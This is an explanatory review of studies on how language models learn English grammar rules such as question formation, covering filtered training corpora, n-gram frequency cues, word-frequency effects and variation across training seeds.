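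Dividing by the word-frequency probability keeps a phrase from scoring well just because its words are common. This matters when the corpora differ, because removing sentences also changes how common their words are.

A model passes an item only if the correct phrase scores higher than all four faulty ones. Models trained on the whole corpus passed 70% of items, and those trained without the construction passed 47%. Misra and Mahowald put chance at 6.25% by treating the four comparisons as independent coin tosses. A model that scored the five versions at random would rank the correct one first 20% of the time, but 47% is far above that too.

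Misra and Mahowald replaced every example of the construction with an ungrammatical version in an invented word order, such as "ninety whopping a pages", and trained models on the result. These models passed 37% of the test items for the invented order, despite having seen thousands of examples of it. Models that had never seen the real construction did better when tested on it, so the rest of English must contain a good deal of indirect evidence for that construction.

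Misra and Mahowald tested possible sources of evidence for the construction by removing them one at a time, along with the construction itself, and repeating other sentences to keep the number of tokens the same. Removing phrases like "a few days" and "five miles is a long way", which treat a plural quantity as a single thing, made the unseen construction 36.5% less probable on average. Removing phrases like "the beautiful five days" made almost no difference. As a control, they removed a random set of sentences as large as the largest targeted set, which had less effect than the targeted removals that lowered the construction's probability.

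One of the largest effects came from how often adjectives and numbers follow "a" or "an". In this corpus, adjectives do so about 14.6 times as often as numbers, which alone would favour "a beautiful five days" over "a five beautiful days". When the researchers removed sentences until the two were equally common after the article, the construction became much less probable, so part of what the models learned was which kinds of words tend to follow the article.

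### PoSH-Bench: four classic problems at a child's scale

A hundred million words is more than most children hear by the age of five. Yang and colleagues built PoSH-Bench, whose name stands for the poverty of the stimulus hypothesis, to test models on smaller amounts. It covers four phenomena that linguists have used to argue that children need innate knowledge of grammar:

- **Questions:** "Will the man who did read the book leave?" is acceptable, but "Did the man who read the book will leave?" is not.
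- **Islands:** some parts of a sentence do not allow a question word to move out of them. "What did the girl see that he likes?" is acceptable, but "What did the girl see whether he likes?" is not.
- **Binding:** a word like "herself" must refer to a noun in the right structural position. In "The boy said the girl likes herself", it can only refer to the girl, so "himself" would be wrong.
- **"Wanna":** "When do you wanna laugh?" is acceptable, but "Who do you wanna laugh?" is not.

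The four types divide into nine subtypes, each with 500 minimal pairs. The training corpora contain about 10, 30 or 50 million words. Roughly three quarters of the words come from transcribed speech, such as conversations with children and film subtitles, and the rest come from simple written text, including children's stories.

At each size there are two versions with the same number of sentences. One has no direct evidence that the filters can detect. The other has sentences containing direct evidence put back at their natural rate, about 0.22% of sentences for questions and 0.07% for binding. The filters cover only these two phenomena. Yang and colleagues found no direct positive evidence to remove for islands or "wanna", where the learner has to discover that a form is forbidden.

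For questions, they checked 1,000 of about 11,000 remaining sentences that had a question mark and at least two auxiliaries, and found no misses. For binding, they found six misses among 1,000 of the 5,700 remaining sentences with a word like "herself". They estimated about 30 such misses in 1.5 million sentences and considered this negligible.

The table gives the transformers' accuracy in per cent, averaged over three seeds.

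| Phenomenon | 10M, removed | 10M, kept | 30M, removed | 30M, kept | 50M, removed | 50M, kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 55.7 | 55.0 | 54.7 | 53.3 | 53.8 | 54.1 |
| Binding | 52.8 | 53.4 | 57.6 | 57.3 | 65.1 | 62.1 |
| Islands | 68.2 | 67.9 | 72.0 | 78.9 | 72.2 | 76.2 |
| "Wanna" | 77.7 | 64.9 | 70.1 | 61.5 | 84.9 | 75.2 |

Direct evidence had no consistent effect. On questions and binding, where the corpora differed in direct evidence, the scores were never more than three points apart. The models without direct evidence also scored above chance on all four phenomena, even when trained on 10 million words.

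Scoring above chance means little here, because with 1,500 question pairs even 54% is statistically significant. The models barely learned the rule for questions from either corpus. Direct evidence at its natural frequency therefore did not help these models much, but the results do not show that indirect evidence was an adequate substitute for it. Training on 100 million words of unfiltered text did not help with questions either, with a score of 51.9%.

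The kind of text made more difference than the direct evidence. Transformers trained on the same amounts of Wikipedia scored between 58.7% and 61.0% on questions. (The paper's discussion says that the child-oriented corpora gave better results on questions, but its own scores show the opposite.)

The averages for binding combine two different results. With 50 million words and no direct evidence, the transformers scored 79.9% on pairs like the one about the boy and the girl, but only 50.3% on pairs like "The boy said the girl's dad likes himself", where the wrong version has "herself". In both examples, a linear rule that matches the pronoun to the nearest noun would also give the right answer. The high score is therefore weak evidence for a hierarchical rule, and the low score suggests that the models had not reliably learned either rule.

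### What else a filter changes

The largest and most consistent differences in the table are for "wanna", although the original corpora contained no direct evidence about "wanna" to remove. On the filtered corpora, transformers did about 9 to 13 points better and LSTMs did 4 to 9 points worse. Something other than the removal of direct evidence must have caused these differences.

Yang and colleagues warn that their filter may do more than remove evidence. Questions with a relative clause in the subject are among the more complex sentences in the corpus, so removing them makes the corpus simpler. They suggest this may make the question rule easier to learn from the simpler sentences that remain, even without the decisive examples. Filtering also makes "wanna" questions a larger share of the remaining questions, which might explain the transformers' improvement.

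The warning is sound, but these filters seem to remove too little text to have had such effects. Together they remove less than 0.3% of sentences, so if "wanna" questions made up 1% of the corpus before filtering, they would make up about 1.003% afterwards. The average sentence in the 10-million-word corpora is 7.11 words long without the direct evidence and 7.13 with it. Variation between training runs may matter more, since there were only three seeds per corpus and the "wanna" scores sometimes varied widely between them.

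Side effects are a bigger concern when a filter removes a common construction. Patil and colleagues' filter for subjects with a prepositional phrase discards 18.5% of sentences, and these tend to be long. After the researchers cut every corpus to the same number of sentences, the filtered one still had 4.2% fewer tokens than the unfiltered one. A model trained on it encounters fewer long subjects of any kind and fewer nouns between a subject and its verb. The LSTMs' 23-point drop may therefore reflect less exposure to long sentences as well as the loss of direct evidence.

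Researchers can detect such damage by testing constructions that the filter should not affect. Patil found an average change of −0.4 points for LSTMs and almost zero for transformers across all 67 test sets and all the filtered corpora, so the filters did not make the models worse at grammar in general. A more specific control keeps the direct evidence and removes other sentences of the same length and complexity. If accuracy falls by as much as it did with the filter, the missing evidence was not the cause.

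### Models trained on speech to children

Some natural text contains so little direct evidence that researchers can use it to test inductive bias without filtering it. In *How poor is the stimulus?*, Yedetore, Linzen and colleagues (2023) trained LSTMs and transformers on 9.6 million words of adults' speech to children, with ten seeds for each architecture. The models predicted this kind of speech well and did well on most of a broad set of grammar tests.

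They then had to choose between six questions based on the same statement. For "The dog who has seen a boy did try", the options included:

- "Did the dog who has seen a boy try?", which follows the hierarchical rule.
- "Has the dog who seen a boy did try?", which follows the linear rule.
- "Has the dog who has seen a boy try?", which puts a copy of the first auxiliary at the front but deletes the main one.

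The models chose the type with the copied auxiliary most often. The correct type was the second-rarest choice. Even counting another type that moves the main auxiliary without deleting the original, LSTMs chose a question based purely on hierarchy only 26% of the time and transformers 27%, compared with 33% for picking at random. More than 70% of the time, the models chose a question that depended at least partly on word order.

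In a second experiment, Yedetore and colleagues trained models to turn statements into questions, using 10,870 pairs based on real speech to children. Some of the models had first learned to predict words in the larger corpus, so they could draw on indirect evidence from other kinds of sentences. These models did not learn the hierarchical rule either. Their output depended on word order and on the specific words in the sentence.

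These results do not necessarily contradict PoSH-Bench, where transformers trained on a similar amount of text scored above chance on questions, because the two tests offer different alternatives. In the PoSH-Bench example, the wrong question is the one produced by the linear rule. That example does not include the question with a copied auxiliary, which Yedetore and colleagues' models ranked highest. A model can rank the hierarchical question above the linear one and still rank the copied-auxiliary question above both. Together, the two studies suggest that about 10 million words of mostly spoken language give these architectures at best a slight preference for the correct rule.

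### Searching for the indirect evidence

Misra and Mahowald had to guess which sentences might support their construction before they could remove them. Dai and colleagues instead used influence functions, which estimate from the finished model how much each training sentence affects a chosen behaviour. Measuring this directly would mean retraining the model without each sentence in turn, which would take millions of training runs.

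The behaviour in this case is the model's preference in minimal pairs. For each pair, let m be the log-probability of the acceptable sentence minus that of the unacceptable one. The loss is

loss = log(1 + e<sup>−m</sup>)

This is 0.69 when the model is indifferent (m = 0) and 0.05 when it firmly prefers the acceptable sentence (m = 3). Unlike accuracy, it changes smoothly as the weights change, so one can calculate which small changes to the weights would improve or worsen it. The effect of leaving out sentence i is then approximately

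change in loss ≈ (1/N) × qᵀ H⁻¹ gᵢ

Here N is the number of training sentences. The vector q gives how much the loss on the minimal pairs changes with each weight, and gᵢ gives the same for training sentence i. H measures how sharply the training loss curves around the final weights, which affects how far they would move if the sentence were missing. A sentence has high influence when learning to predict it also strengthens the model's preference for grammatical sentences. H is too large to invert, so Dai and colleagues approximated it. They also rescaled the scores so that sentences with unusually large effects on the weights would not dominate the ranking.

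They applied this to the areas of grammar that Patil and colleagues had tested, using nearly the same filters and transformers trained on the same sample of Wikipedia. For each phenomenon, they removed 60,000 sentences of indirect evidence, about 2.5% of the corpus. The models retrained without these sentences started from the same initial weights as those retrained without matched random sentences. The final test used different minimal pairs from the ranking.

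The table shows four of the results, in per cent.

| Phenomenon | Full corpus | Without matched random sentences | Without indirect evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement in "that store" | 94.1 | 94.2 | 85.6 |
| Agreement in "A sketch of lights doesn't appear" | 90.1 | 90.1 | 80.4 |
| "Ever" and similar words after "only" | 81.9 | 83.9 | 42.0 |
| "It's herself who Karen criticized" | 55.4 | 50.7 | 6.3 |

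Removing the indirect evidence lowered accuracy more than removing the matched sentences did, for all 15 phenomena and all five sets of initial weights. The extra loss ranged from 3 to 44 percentage points, with a median of about 12. Removing the evidence for one phenomenon lowered accuracy on that phenomenon by a median of 11.4 points, but on the others by a median of only 0.3.

Guessing would give a score of about 50%, so the retrained models' 6.3% shows a strong preference for the wrong sentence. Dai and colleagues had removed the sentences that most favoured the right answer and left in all those that favoured the wrong one, so the remaining text was slanted against the rule. They acknowledge that, for poorly learned constructions, the removal may affect only how models treat the sentence patterns used in the test.

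The influential sentences tended to resemble the test sentences in structure. For the pair "A lot of patients who can sell some couch didn't investigate themselves/itself", one influential sentence was "Several of ESPN's personalities also portray themselves". It has no relative clause, but "themselves" refers to the subject rather than the nearer name "ESPN". Shared vocabulary mattered less. Removing the 60,000 sentences whose vocabulary was most similar to the test pairs usually changed accuracy little.

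Some of this indirect evidence would count as direct under a broader definition. For agreement between words like "those" and their nouns, the filter removed only nouns that appear in the test, so an influential sentence containing "those products" counted as indirect. Dai and colleagues also did not check the influential sentences by hand for examples the filters missed.

### Learner or data?

Researchers can also add evidence to the training data. In *Large Language Models and the Argument from the Poverty of the Stimulus*, Lan, Chemla and Katzir (2024) tested models on sentences in which one question word belongs in two places, such as "Which report did you file without reading?" Models trained on about as much text as a child hears did not learn the pattern adequately. When the researchers added examples of such constructions to the training data, one model improved considerably. Its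 initial failure therefore came at least partly from a lack of usable evidence in natural text. Lan, Chemla and Katzir take this as tentative support for the poverty-of-the-stimulus argument.

Adding evidence works like a control task, since it shows whether a model can learn the rule at all. But improving on a pattern after direct training on it doesn't indicate a bias towards it. A child who learns the pattern without such examples must have something this model lacks, which might be a different bias or information other than text.

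The odds from the start of the discussion show why a filtered corpus cannot by itself separate the learner from the data. Removing all the direct evidence leaves

odds after training = prior odds × indirect evidence

Suppose one learner starts with odds of 1 to 4 in favour of the hierarchical rule and gets indirect evidence that favours the rule by 8 to 1. Another starts at 2 to 1 in favour and cannot use the indirect evidence. Both end at 2 to 1 and pass the test. If the direct evidence favours the rule by 3 to 1, restoring it takes both learners to 6 to 1, so comparing results from the corpora with and without it does not distinguish them either.

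That comparison is mainly informative about the data. It shows how much the direct evidence adds for a given learner, if the filter has no serious side effects and the learner can use the evidence. Misra and Mahowald's models fell from 70% to 47%, and that 23-point drop measured what 2,448 examples had added to the rest of the corpus. The remaining 47% came from the indirect evidence and the models' bias together.

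To learn about bias, researchers have to keep the corpus fixed and change the learner. Patil and colleagues trained LSTMs and transformers on identical filtered text. The two architectures' opposite results on prepositional phrases and on "only" must come from differences between the learners, because both had the same evidence. But the architectures may differ in how well they use indirect evidence rather than in which rule they would favour without any.

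## Word-frequency cues that imitate a rule

A model can pass a test of grammar without learning any grammar if the right sentences happen to use word sequences that are more common than those in the wrong ones. Some n-gram models pass this way. An n-gram model learns by counting which words follow which, and it predicts each word only from the one or few words before it, so it cannot represent a subject or a relative clause.

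A frequency cue of this kind is another rival rule that fits the training data and gives the same answers as the intended rule on the test items. The test therefore cannot show whether a model has learned the cue or the intended rule, even if it distinguishes the intended rule from the linear rule the researcher had in mind.

### A bigram model that chose the right question

The classic case is a study by Reali and Christiansen (2005), *Uncovering the Richness of the Stimulus*, which argued that speech to children contains enough indirect evidence for learning to form complex questions. They trained a bigram model, which looks back only one word, on 10,705 utterances addressed to children aged 13 to 21 months. None was a yes-no question with a relative clause in its subject. The model then compared 100 pairs of questions like these:

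- "Is the lady who is there eating?"
- "Is the lady who there is eating?"

A model based on counts of word pairs gave the grammatical question a higher probability than the ungrammatical one in 96 of 100 comparisons. Infants are sensitive to statistical patterns in speech, so if counting word pairs is enough to learn the rule for forming these questions, children may not need an innate bias towards it.

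Kam, Stoyneshka and colleagues (2008), in *Bigrams and the Richness of the Stimulus*, repeated the experiment to find out which word pairs were responsible. With 9,643 utterances from the same recordings and 100 new test pairs, their model chose correctly 87 times. Like the original, it used this formula:

P(word | previous word) = 0.5 × (count of the pair / count of the previous word) + 0.5 × (count of the word / number of words in the corpus)

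The second half of the formula is called smoothing. Without it, a single word pair that never occurs in the corpus would make the sentence's probability zero, because that probability is a product.

The grammatical question "Is the little boy who is crying hurt?" and the ungrammatical "Is the little boy who crying is hurt?" share every word pair up to "boy who", so only the last three pairs distinguish them.

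| Question | First pair | Second pair | Third pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical | who is: 0.13484 | is crying: 0.00004 | crying hurt: 0.00003 |
| Ungrammatical | who crying: 0.00004 | crying is: 0.00718 | is hurt: 0.00003 |

Of these six pairs, only "who is" occurs in the corpus. The figures imply that "who" occurs 47 times, and "is" follows it 12 times:

P(is | who) = 0.5 × 12/47 + 0.00718 = 0.12766 + 0.00718 = 0.13484

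The other five pairs get only the smoothing term, which depends on the second word alone. "Is crying" therefore has the same probability as "who crying", and "crying hurt" the same as "is hurt". These cancel out when we divide one sentence's probability by the other's:

(0.13484 × 0.00004 × 0.00003) / (0.00004 × 0.00718 × 0.00003) = 0.13484 / 0.00718 ≈ 19

(Kam and colleagues describe their figures as multiplied by 100,000, but they match the corpus counts only if the factor was 1,000. The ratio is the same either way.)

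The grammatical question is 19 times as probable as the ungrammatical one, entirely because of the word pair "who is". If that pair had never occurred in the corpus, the two questions would have been equally probable.

### Where "who is" came from

Every grammatical question in the test contained "who is" or "that is" at the crucial point, and no ungrammatical one did. Kam and colleagues traced 80 of the model's 87 successes to these two word pairs.

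The corpus contained 12 examples of "who is", all in questions like "Who is in there?", and 23 of "that is", all in statements like "That is a rose." None was in a relative clause. The model succeeded because English happens to use "who" and "that" to introduce relative clauses too.

To confirm this, Kam and colleagues relabelled "who" and "that" as "who-rel" and "that-rel" wherever they introduced a relative clause, in both the corpus and the test. This made the language like Finnish or Hebrew, where the word that introduces a relative clause looks like no other word. In another version they replaced these words with "the", which also has a second use but rarely comes before "is". They then returned to ordinary English and tried other kinds of question:

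- **Object relatives:** "Is the wagon your sister is pushing red?" against "Is the wagon your sister pushing is red?"
- **Questions with "do":** "Does the boy who plays the drum want a cookie?" against "Does the boy who play the drum wants a cookie?"
- **Dutch:** questions that move the main verb itself to the front, with a model trained on 21,557 utterances to Dutch children.

The table gives the results in per cent. "Undecided" means that the two questions had equal probability.

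| Test | Correct | Wrong | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original type of question | 87 | 13 | 0 |
| Relabelled "who" and "that" | 18 | 36 | 46 |
| "The" in place of "who" and "that" | 18 | 37 | 45 |
| Object relatives | 35 | 15 | 50 |
| Questions with "do" | 49 | 51 | 0 |
| Dutch | 32.5 | 55 | 12.5 |

The fall from 87% to 18% slightly overstates the model's decline, because almost half the relabelled pairs ended in a tie. Breaking the ties at random raises the score to about 41%, which is still no better than guessing. The same adjustment gives 60% for object relatives, so the corpus may contain a weak cue for those. None of the other tests gave any sign that the model could form questions in general.

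Kam and colleagues considered the objection that the overlap between the two uses of "who" is useful information, which relabelling unfairly takes away. But a child who treated the two uses as the same word should also make mistakes such as "Hug the boy who is the dog barking at", because "who" in a question brings the verb forward. The researchers knew of no evidence that children do this, or that languages without the overlap are harder to learn.

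Kam and colleagues did not conclude that children's input is too poor to learn from, because their corpora were small and a more powerful learner might find cues that a bigram model misses. But Reali and Christiansen had tested their more powerful learners, including a neural network, only on the type of question that a bigram model could already answer.

### N-gram models on newer tests

Yang and colleagues included n-gram models in PoSH-Bench, their test of four classic problems in grammar. They trained 5-gram models, which predict each word from the previous four, on the same corpora as the neural models. The table gives percentage accuracy after training on 10 million words without direct evidence.

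| Phenomenon | 5-gram | LSTM | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 60.7 | 53.4 | 55.7 |
| "Wanna" | 77.4 | 65.3 | 77.7 |
| Islands | 58.3 | 74.7 | 68.2 |
| Binding | 45.3 | 49.8 | 52.8 |

The transformer scored above chance on questions and "wanna", but a 5-gram model, which only counts short word sequences, did better on questions and equally well on "wanna". Those two scores are therefore poor evidence that the transformer had learned anything about structure. The results on islands are better evidence, because both neural models scored well above the 5-gram model.

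The "wanna" test shows how hard it is to control for word frequency. Comparing "Who do you want to go?" with the ungrammatical "Who do you wanna go?" would let a model pass by choosing the more common form, because "want to" is much more common than "wanna" in all the corpora. Yang and colleagues avoided this by putting "wanna" in both sentences and changing only the question word, such as "when" to "who". But question words also differ in how often they occur and in which words follow them.

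The 5-gram model's results suggest that it relied on a few such counts. With 50 million words, it scored 74.6% on "wanna" after training on the filtered corpus but 5.8% after training on the version with direct evidence for questions and binding. Guessing would give about 50%, so a small number of word sequences must be shifting its choices in the same direction on almost all the pairs, as "who is" did in the earlier experiment.

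Frequency can also make a model look worse than it is. After training on 10 million words of Wikipedia, the transformer scored 25.6% on "wanna" and the LSTM 7.6%. Only 0.011% of sentences in the 100-million-word Wikipedia corpus contain "wanna", about 470 out of 4.3 million, so at the same rate the 10-million-word corpus would have fewer than 50. Yang and colleagues suggest that these models had too little evidence to learn how "wanna" works and instead relied on which question words tend to go with which verbs. The same may be true of GPT-2, which scored 43.6% despite training on 40 gigabytes of mostly written text. Scores this low are not evidence of a bias against the correct rule if the models barely encountered the word.

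Older tests have similar weaknesses. BLiMP, a widely used set of minimal pairs, covers 67 types of contrast in English grammar. *Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition* (2023) points out that in four of BLiMP's six tests of subject-verb agreement, the verb is right next to its subject, so a bigram model could pass them. *BLiMPPI* (2026), a multilingual test of words like "ever" that need a negative or similar context, reports an average accuracy of 63.2% for n-gram models, compared with 50% for guessing.

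### What an n-gram score implies about a neural network

If an n-gram model passes a test, a neural network's success on the same test is weaker evidence that the network has learned the hierarchical rule. Suppose a network that has learned the rule passes nine times out of ten. If a second network that relies on common word sequences passes just as often, a pass favours neither explanation. If the second network passes only one time in ten, a pass favours the hierarchical rule by 9 to 1. The n-gram model's score helps a researcher judge which case applies.

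The n-gram model's success shows only that word sequences in the training data provide a cue good enough to pass the test. A network might ignore that cue and pass because it has learned the rule.

Breaking down the scores by item type can help tell these possibilities apart. After training on 50 million filtered words, the 5-gram model and the transformer had similar averages on PoSH-Bench questions, 56.9% and 53.8%, but they did well on different items.

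| Relative clause in the question | 5-gram | Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| "the man who did read the book" | 48.4 | 58.9 |
| "the man who the boy did see" | 62.4 | 52.8 |
| "the man the boy did see" | 60.0 | 49.7 |

If the transformer had relied on the same counts as the 5-gram model, it should have done best on the lower two rows. Instead, it was above chance mainly on the top row, so it was probably using something else, possibly another surface cue. It had not learned a general rule, since it hardly did better than guessing on the two types in the lower rows.

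An n-gram model's failure can also mislead, because outscoring the model rules out only the cues it can count. On binding pairs like "The boy said the girl likes herself", which a nearest-noun rule can solve, the transformer scored 79.9% and the 5-gram model 35.8%. The transformer had clearly learned something beyond common word sequences, but perhaps only the nearest-noun rule. A 5-gram model cannot apply even that rule to new nouns, because it has no category for nouns that refer to women.

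Researchers can identify the cue a network uses more directly by intervening on the network itself. *Filling in the Mechanisms* (2026) intervened on models trained on the BabyLM corpus to see how they link a question word to the gap it leaves later in the sentence. The models had learned representations tied to particular words and constructions rather than one general representation. Researchers can also intervene on the training data and see how the model's behaviour changes.

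### How word frequency affects a neural model's grammar

In *Frequency Effects on Syntactic Rule Learning in Transformers*, Wei, Garrette and colleagues (2021) altered BERT's pretraining data. The model has to fill in a missing verb, as in "The section ___ nothing", and passes if it scores "adds" higher than "add". They first compared BERT with two methods that use no grammatical rules. One picks the verb form that is more common overall, and the other picks the form that occurs more often with that subject.

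The table gives error rates in per cent. The natural sentences come from Wikipedia. The nonsense sentences combine nouns, verbs and contexts at random, as in "The isometry in the gulf markets santa catalina island." A subject and verb count as "seen" if they occurred together in at least one training sentence.

| Method | Natural, seen | Natural, unseen | Nonsense, seen | Nonsense, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
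| More common verb form | 39.1 | 39.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| More common with this subject | 22.9 | 50.0 | 41.2 | 50.0 |
| BERT | 3.3 | 8.8 | 15.6 | 17.6 |

BERT made few errors even when a subject and verb had never occurred together in its training data, so it had not just memorised combinations. But it was much more accurate when the right verb form was more common than the wrong one. On nonsense sentences, its error rate was 2.2% when the right form was at least 16 times as common as the wrong one, and 62.5% when the wrong form was at least 16 times as common.

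Those figures are only correlations, and common verbs differ from rare ones in other ways. Wei and colleagues therefore removed every sentence containing any of 60 chosen verbs from the training text, then put back a set number of them. In one series of models, the singular and plural forms of each verb occurred equally often, from 1 to 10,000 times each. Errors fell steadily as the verbs became more common. In another series, they kept one form of each verb at 100 or 1,000 occurrences and varied the other from 1 to 10,000. As the varied form became more common, BERT chose it more often, even when it was wrong.

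Wei and colleagues then used probes to find out why. When a verb was rare, a probe often could not determine from BERT's internal activity whether the verb was singular or plural. BERT may have learned the rule but been unable to apply it to that verb. But when one form was much more common than the other, the probe identified the rarer form as well as before, and BERT still tended to choose the common one. The experiment could not determine whether the frequency of the common form overrode the rule or BERT had no general rule.

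A neural model can generalise to new combinations and still be affected by word frequency, so its score depends partly on which words the test uses. In Wei and colleagues' natural sentences, 70% of the verbs were plural, and always picking the more common form was right 61% of the time. The nonsense sentences used both forms of every verb equally often, so the same strategy was right only 50% of the time.

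Frequency seems to matter most when a model has little else to go on. Başar, Matusevych and colleagues (2026), in *Modal Sense Disambiguation in Language Models*, studied "may" and "must", which can express either permission and obligation or a belief about what is likely. On sentences without any context, GPT-2's internal representations matched the right sense 99% of the time when it was the usual one for that word, but only 26% of the time for the rarer sense of "may" and 8% for that of "must". On another set of sentences, where the context made the meaning clear, it was right at least 95% of the time for every sense. (Başar and colleagues took the frequencies from published counts, not from GPT-2's own training data.)

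A related kind of shortcut can appear partway through training and then fade. *CxMP* (Oba and Sugawara, 2026) tested whether models understand the roles that a sentence gives to the people in it. After "Gianna left Nancy with a receipt", the model has to decide whether Gianna or Nancy provided the receipt. Other items swap the two names or ask who received the receipt. A model that tends to pick "Gianna", or always picks the first name in the sentence, gets some of these items right and others wrong.

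Oba and Sugawara measured this bias as the difference in accuracy between matching sets of items, at several points in the training of two OLMo 2 models. The difference was small early in training, when the models were mostly guessing, grew as they adopted shortcuts, and shrank as they became more accurate. Swapping the people had the most effect for ordinary nouns, such as "teacher" and "student", where a model can guess from its training data who usually teaches whom. If the test had included only one version of each item, a model midway through training could have appeared to understand sentences when it was using a shortcut.

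### Keeping frequency out of the test

The simplest precaution is to train n-gram models on the same corpus as the neural model and report their scores for each construction. This takes little compute, and a high score indicates that word-frequency cues could explain the neural model's success, which the researcher should know before claiming that it learned a rule. A low score is weaker evidence that such cues are absent, and how weak depends on the language. *BLiMPPI* notes that Turkish expresses negation with part of a word, which is hard to detect for a model that counts whole words. In such languages, it helps to add n-gram models that count characters.

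Matching word frequencies is a more direct remedy. *Child-Directed Language Does Not Consistently Boost Syntax Learning in Language Models* (2025) tested agreement with minimal pairs whose subjects and verbs were balanced for frequency in the training data. This helps when a model might score a verb form higher just because it is common, but it would not have helped with Reali and Christiansen's questions. The two questions in each pair contain the same words, and the cue was their order. Matching the frequencies of adjacent word pairs as well is often impossible, because the grammatical question has to contain "who is".

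Exact matching is also difficult because meaning affects probability. *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?* (2025) argues that comparing sentences within a minimal pair helps separate grammar from meaning, but notes that the pairs researchers construct are not always minimal.

**Rare words** are less likely to have appeared together in a model's training data. *FreqBLiMP* (White and Arase, 2026) rebuilt all 67 types of BLiMP contrast with nouns, verbs and adjectives at three levels of frequency. The common words occur roughly 3 to 300 times per million words, and the rarest about 0.016 to 0.16 times. The share of related words, such as a verb and its object, that never occurred together in a large reference corpus rose from 17.7% with common words to 86.3% with the rarest. Yet across seven pretrained models, accuracy was only 0.6 to 2.6 percentage points lower with the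 rarest words than with common ones. Familiar combinations of content words therefore explain little of these models' overall accuracy.

Accuracy on some tests changed by more than the average, in both directions. It fell by about 14 points on one test of passives, because choosing between "Splicers weren't readjusted" and "Splicers weren't flounced" requires knowing which of the verbs takes an object. It rose by about 9 points on one test of agreement, perhaps because rare words remove misleading combinations such as "the man bags", where "bags" looks like a noun.

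Rare words also make a test harder for people. On the types of contrast where the models' scores had dropped, native speakers answered "cannot decide" 15.6% of the time with common words and 32.5% with the rarest. When White and Arase kept only the items on which at least two of three people chose the intended answer, the models' drop shrank from 6.7 to 4.2 points. Lower scores with rare words may therefore reflect confusing sentences as well as a weak grasp of grammar. White and Arase also left words like "who" and "is" unchanged, so their method would not remove the cue that Kam and colleagues found. The method might even strengthen that cue, since fewer of the other word pairs would occur in the corpus to offset it.

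**Invented words** rule out learned associations with the words themselves, because the model has never seen them. When Oba and Sugawara replaced the content words in four of their constructions with invented ones, the accuracy of Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters dropped sharply but stayed slightly above chance. The model seems to have relied heavily on word meanings, though the unnatural sentences may also have made it look less able than it is. The invented words kept endings like "-ed" and "-ing", which give some clues to the structure.

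**Counterbalancing** leaves the cue in place but makes it right as often as it is wrong. In the harder binding pairs in PoSH-Bench, such as "The boy said the girl's dad likes himself", the right answer is "himself" half the time and "herself" the other half. A model that always assigns "himself" a higher probability therefore scores 50%. The 5-gram models scored between 49.6% and 50.4% on these pairs whichever corpus they were trained on, so the counterbalancing seems to have worked. Counterbalancing protects only against preferences for whatever the researcher swaps, and some cues cannot be swapped. For example, Reali and Christiansen's test could not have "who is" in the wrong question half the time without changing the construction.

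Relabelling words with two uses, as Kam and colleagues did with "who" and "that", can show whether a cue comes from an unrelated use of the same word. A researcher has to retrain the model on the relabelled text, and finding every relative clause in a large corpus requires a parser, which will make mistakes. The labels also make the text easier for the model by marking which words introduce a relative clause.

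**Varying the construction** lets researchers test for a rule without knowing the cue in advance. A frequency cue that favours the right answer in one construction is unlikely to favour it in all the others, whereas a general rule for questions should apply to every kind of relative clause and to questions with "do". Researchers tested networks on tense as well as questions for the same reason. But constructions also differ in difficulty, and a model may fail on a new construction because it has not learned enough about the words in it, as happened with "wanna" in training on Wikipedia. Each construction therefore needs its own control task.

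**Item-level regression** estimates how much of a model's preference a known cue can account for. For each test pair, the researcher takes the logarithm of the ratio between the two sentences' probabilities, first from the neural model and then from an n-gram model, and fits an equation such as

neural margin = a + b × n-gram margin + c × difference in word frequency + error

For the question about the crying boy, the bigram model's margin is the natural logarithm of 19, or about 2.9. Here b estimates how closely the neural model's preferences follow the n-gram model's, and a is the preference that would remain if neither cue favoured either sentence. If a is clearly above zero, those cues do not fully explain the result.

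This works only if the cue varies across the test. If "who is" favours the grammatical question by about the same amount in every pair, the researcher cannot separate a from b, because the rule and the cue always favour the same question. The researcher then has to add pairs in which the cue is absent or favours the ungrammatical question. These pairs are disambiguating data for the rule and the cue, as red triangles are for shape and colour.

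## Separating a stable bias from the accidents of training

Even a test free of surface cues shows only what one trained network learned. A network trained on the same data with a different seed may learn the other rule, so one run is very little evidence about an architecture or a training method.

### An average that describes no run

Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained transformers on McCoy and colleagues' question task, using 80 seeds for each setting. The training sets differed only in the statements the networks had to copy, some of which had a relative clause on the subject. When 90% of the copied statements had such a clause, the average score for the hierarchical rule on disambiguating questions was 68.8%.

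The runs behind that average formed two clusters, one near 100% and one near 0%. The average could be mistaken for the score of a network that usually follows the hierarchical rule and sometimes slips, but 55 runs at exactly 100% and 25 at exactly 0% would have produced the same figure.

The distribution of results depended on the depth of the network. With the same training data, networks with three layers formed a single cluster around 70%, and few reached 100%. Most networks with six layers reached 100%, but some ended at 0%. An average near 70% could therefore come from shallow networks that apply neither rule consistently or from deeper ones that each consistently apply one rule. Zhao and colleagues suggest that three layers are too few to learn either rule fully.

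A handful of runs can miss such a split. Suppose 55 in 80 runs of a design learn the hierarchical rule and the rest learn the linear one. A researcher who trains one network has a 31% chance of getting the less common result. Three runs will all agree about 36% of the time, and five about 16% of the time, and that agreement could persuade the researcher that the seed doesn't matter.

The clusters remained when Zhao and colleagues measured the probability that networks gave to the correct answers, which suggests that marking each answer right or wrong had not created them. A dip test, which measures how far a set of results departs from the closest distribution with a single peak, found that the split was statistically significant.

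Retraining a large language model 80 times would cost too much, so the researchers randomised only the last attention layer and the output layer of Qwen2.5, a pretrained model, and continued its training on a mix of news text and multiple-choice questions. When questions made up 10% of the mix, some runs of the 0.5-billion-parameter model scored near 0% because they had not learned the answer format, while the others scored at least 25%, the level of guessing. All runs of the 1.5-billion-parameter model scored around 25% or higher. The smaller model's runs differed in whether they learned the answer format, so the result is weak evidence of how often large models would split between rival rules.

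Seeds matter less on some tests. *From Parallels to Divergence* (2026) compared three seeds in each of 3,264 combinations of grammatical phenomenon and training setup, and most results hardly changed from seed to seed. Accuracy tended to be lower on the few phenomena where the seeds differed more. Seeds probably disagree more often when the training data are ambiguous, because a model can fit the data equally well with either rule.

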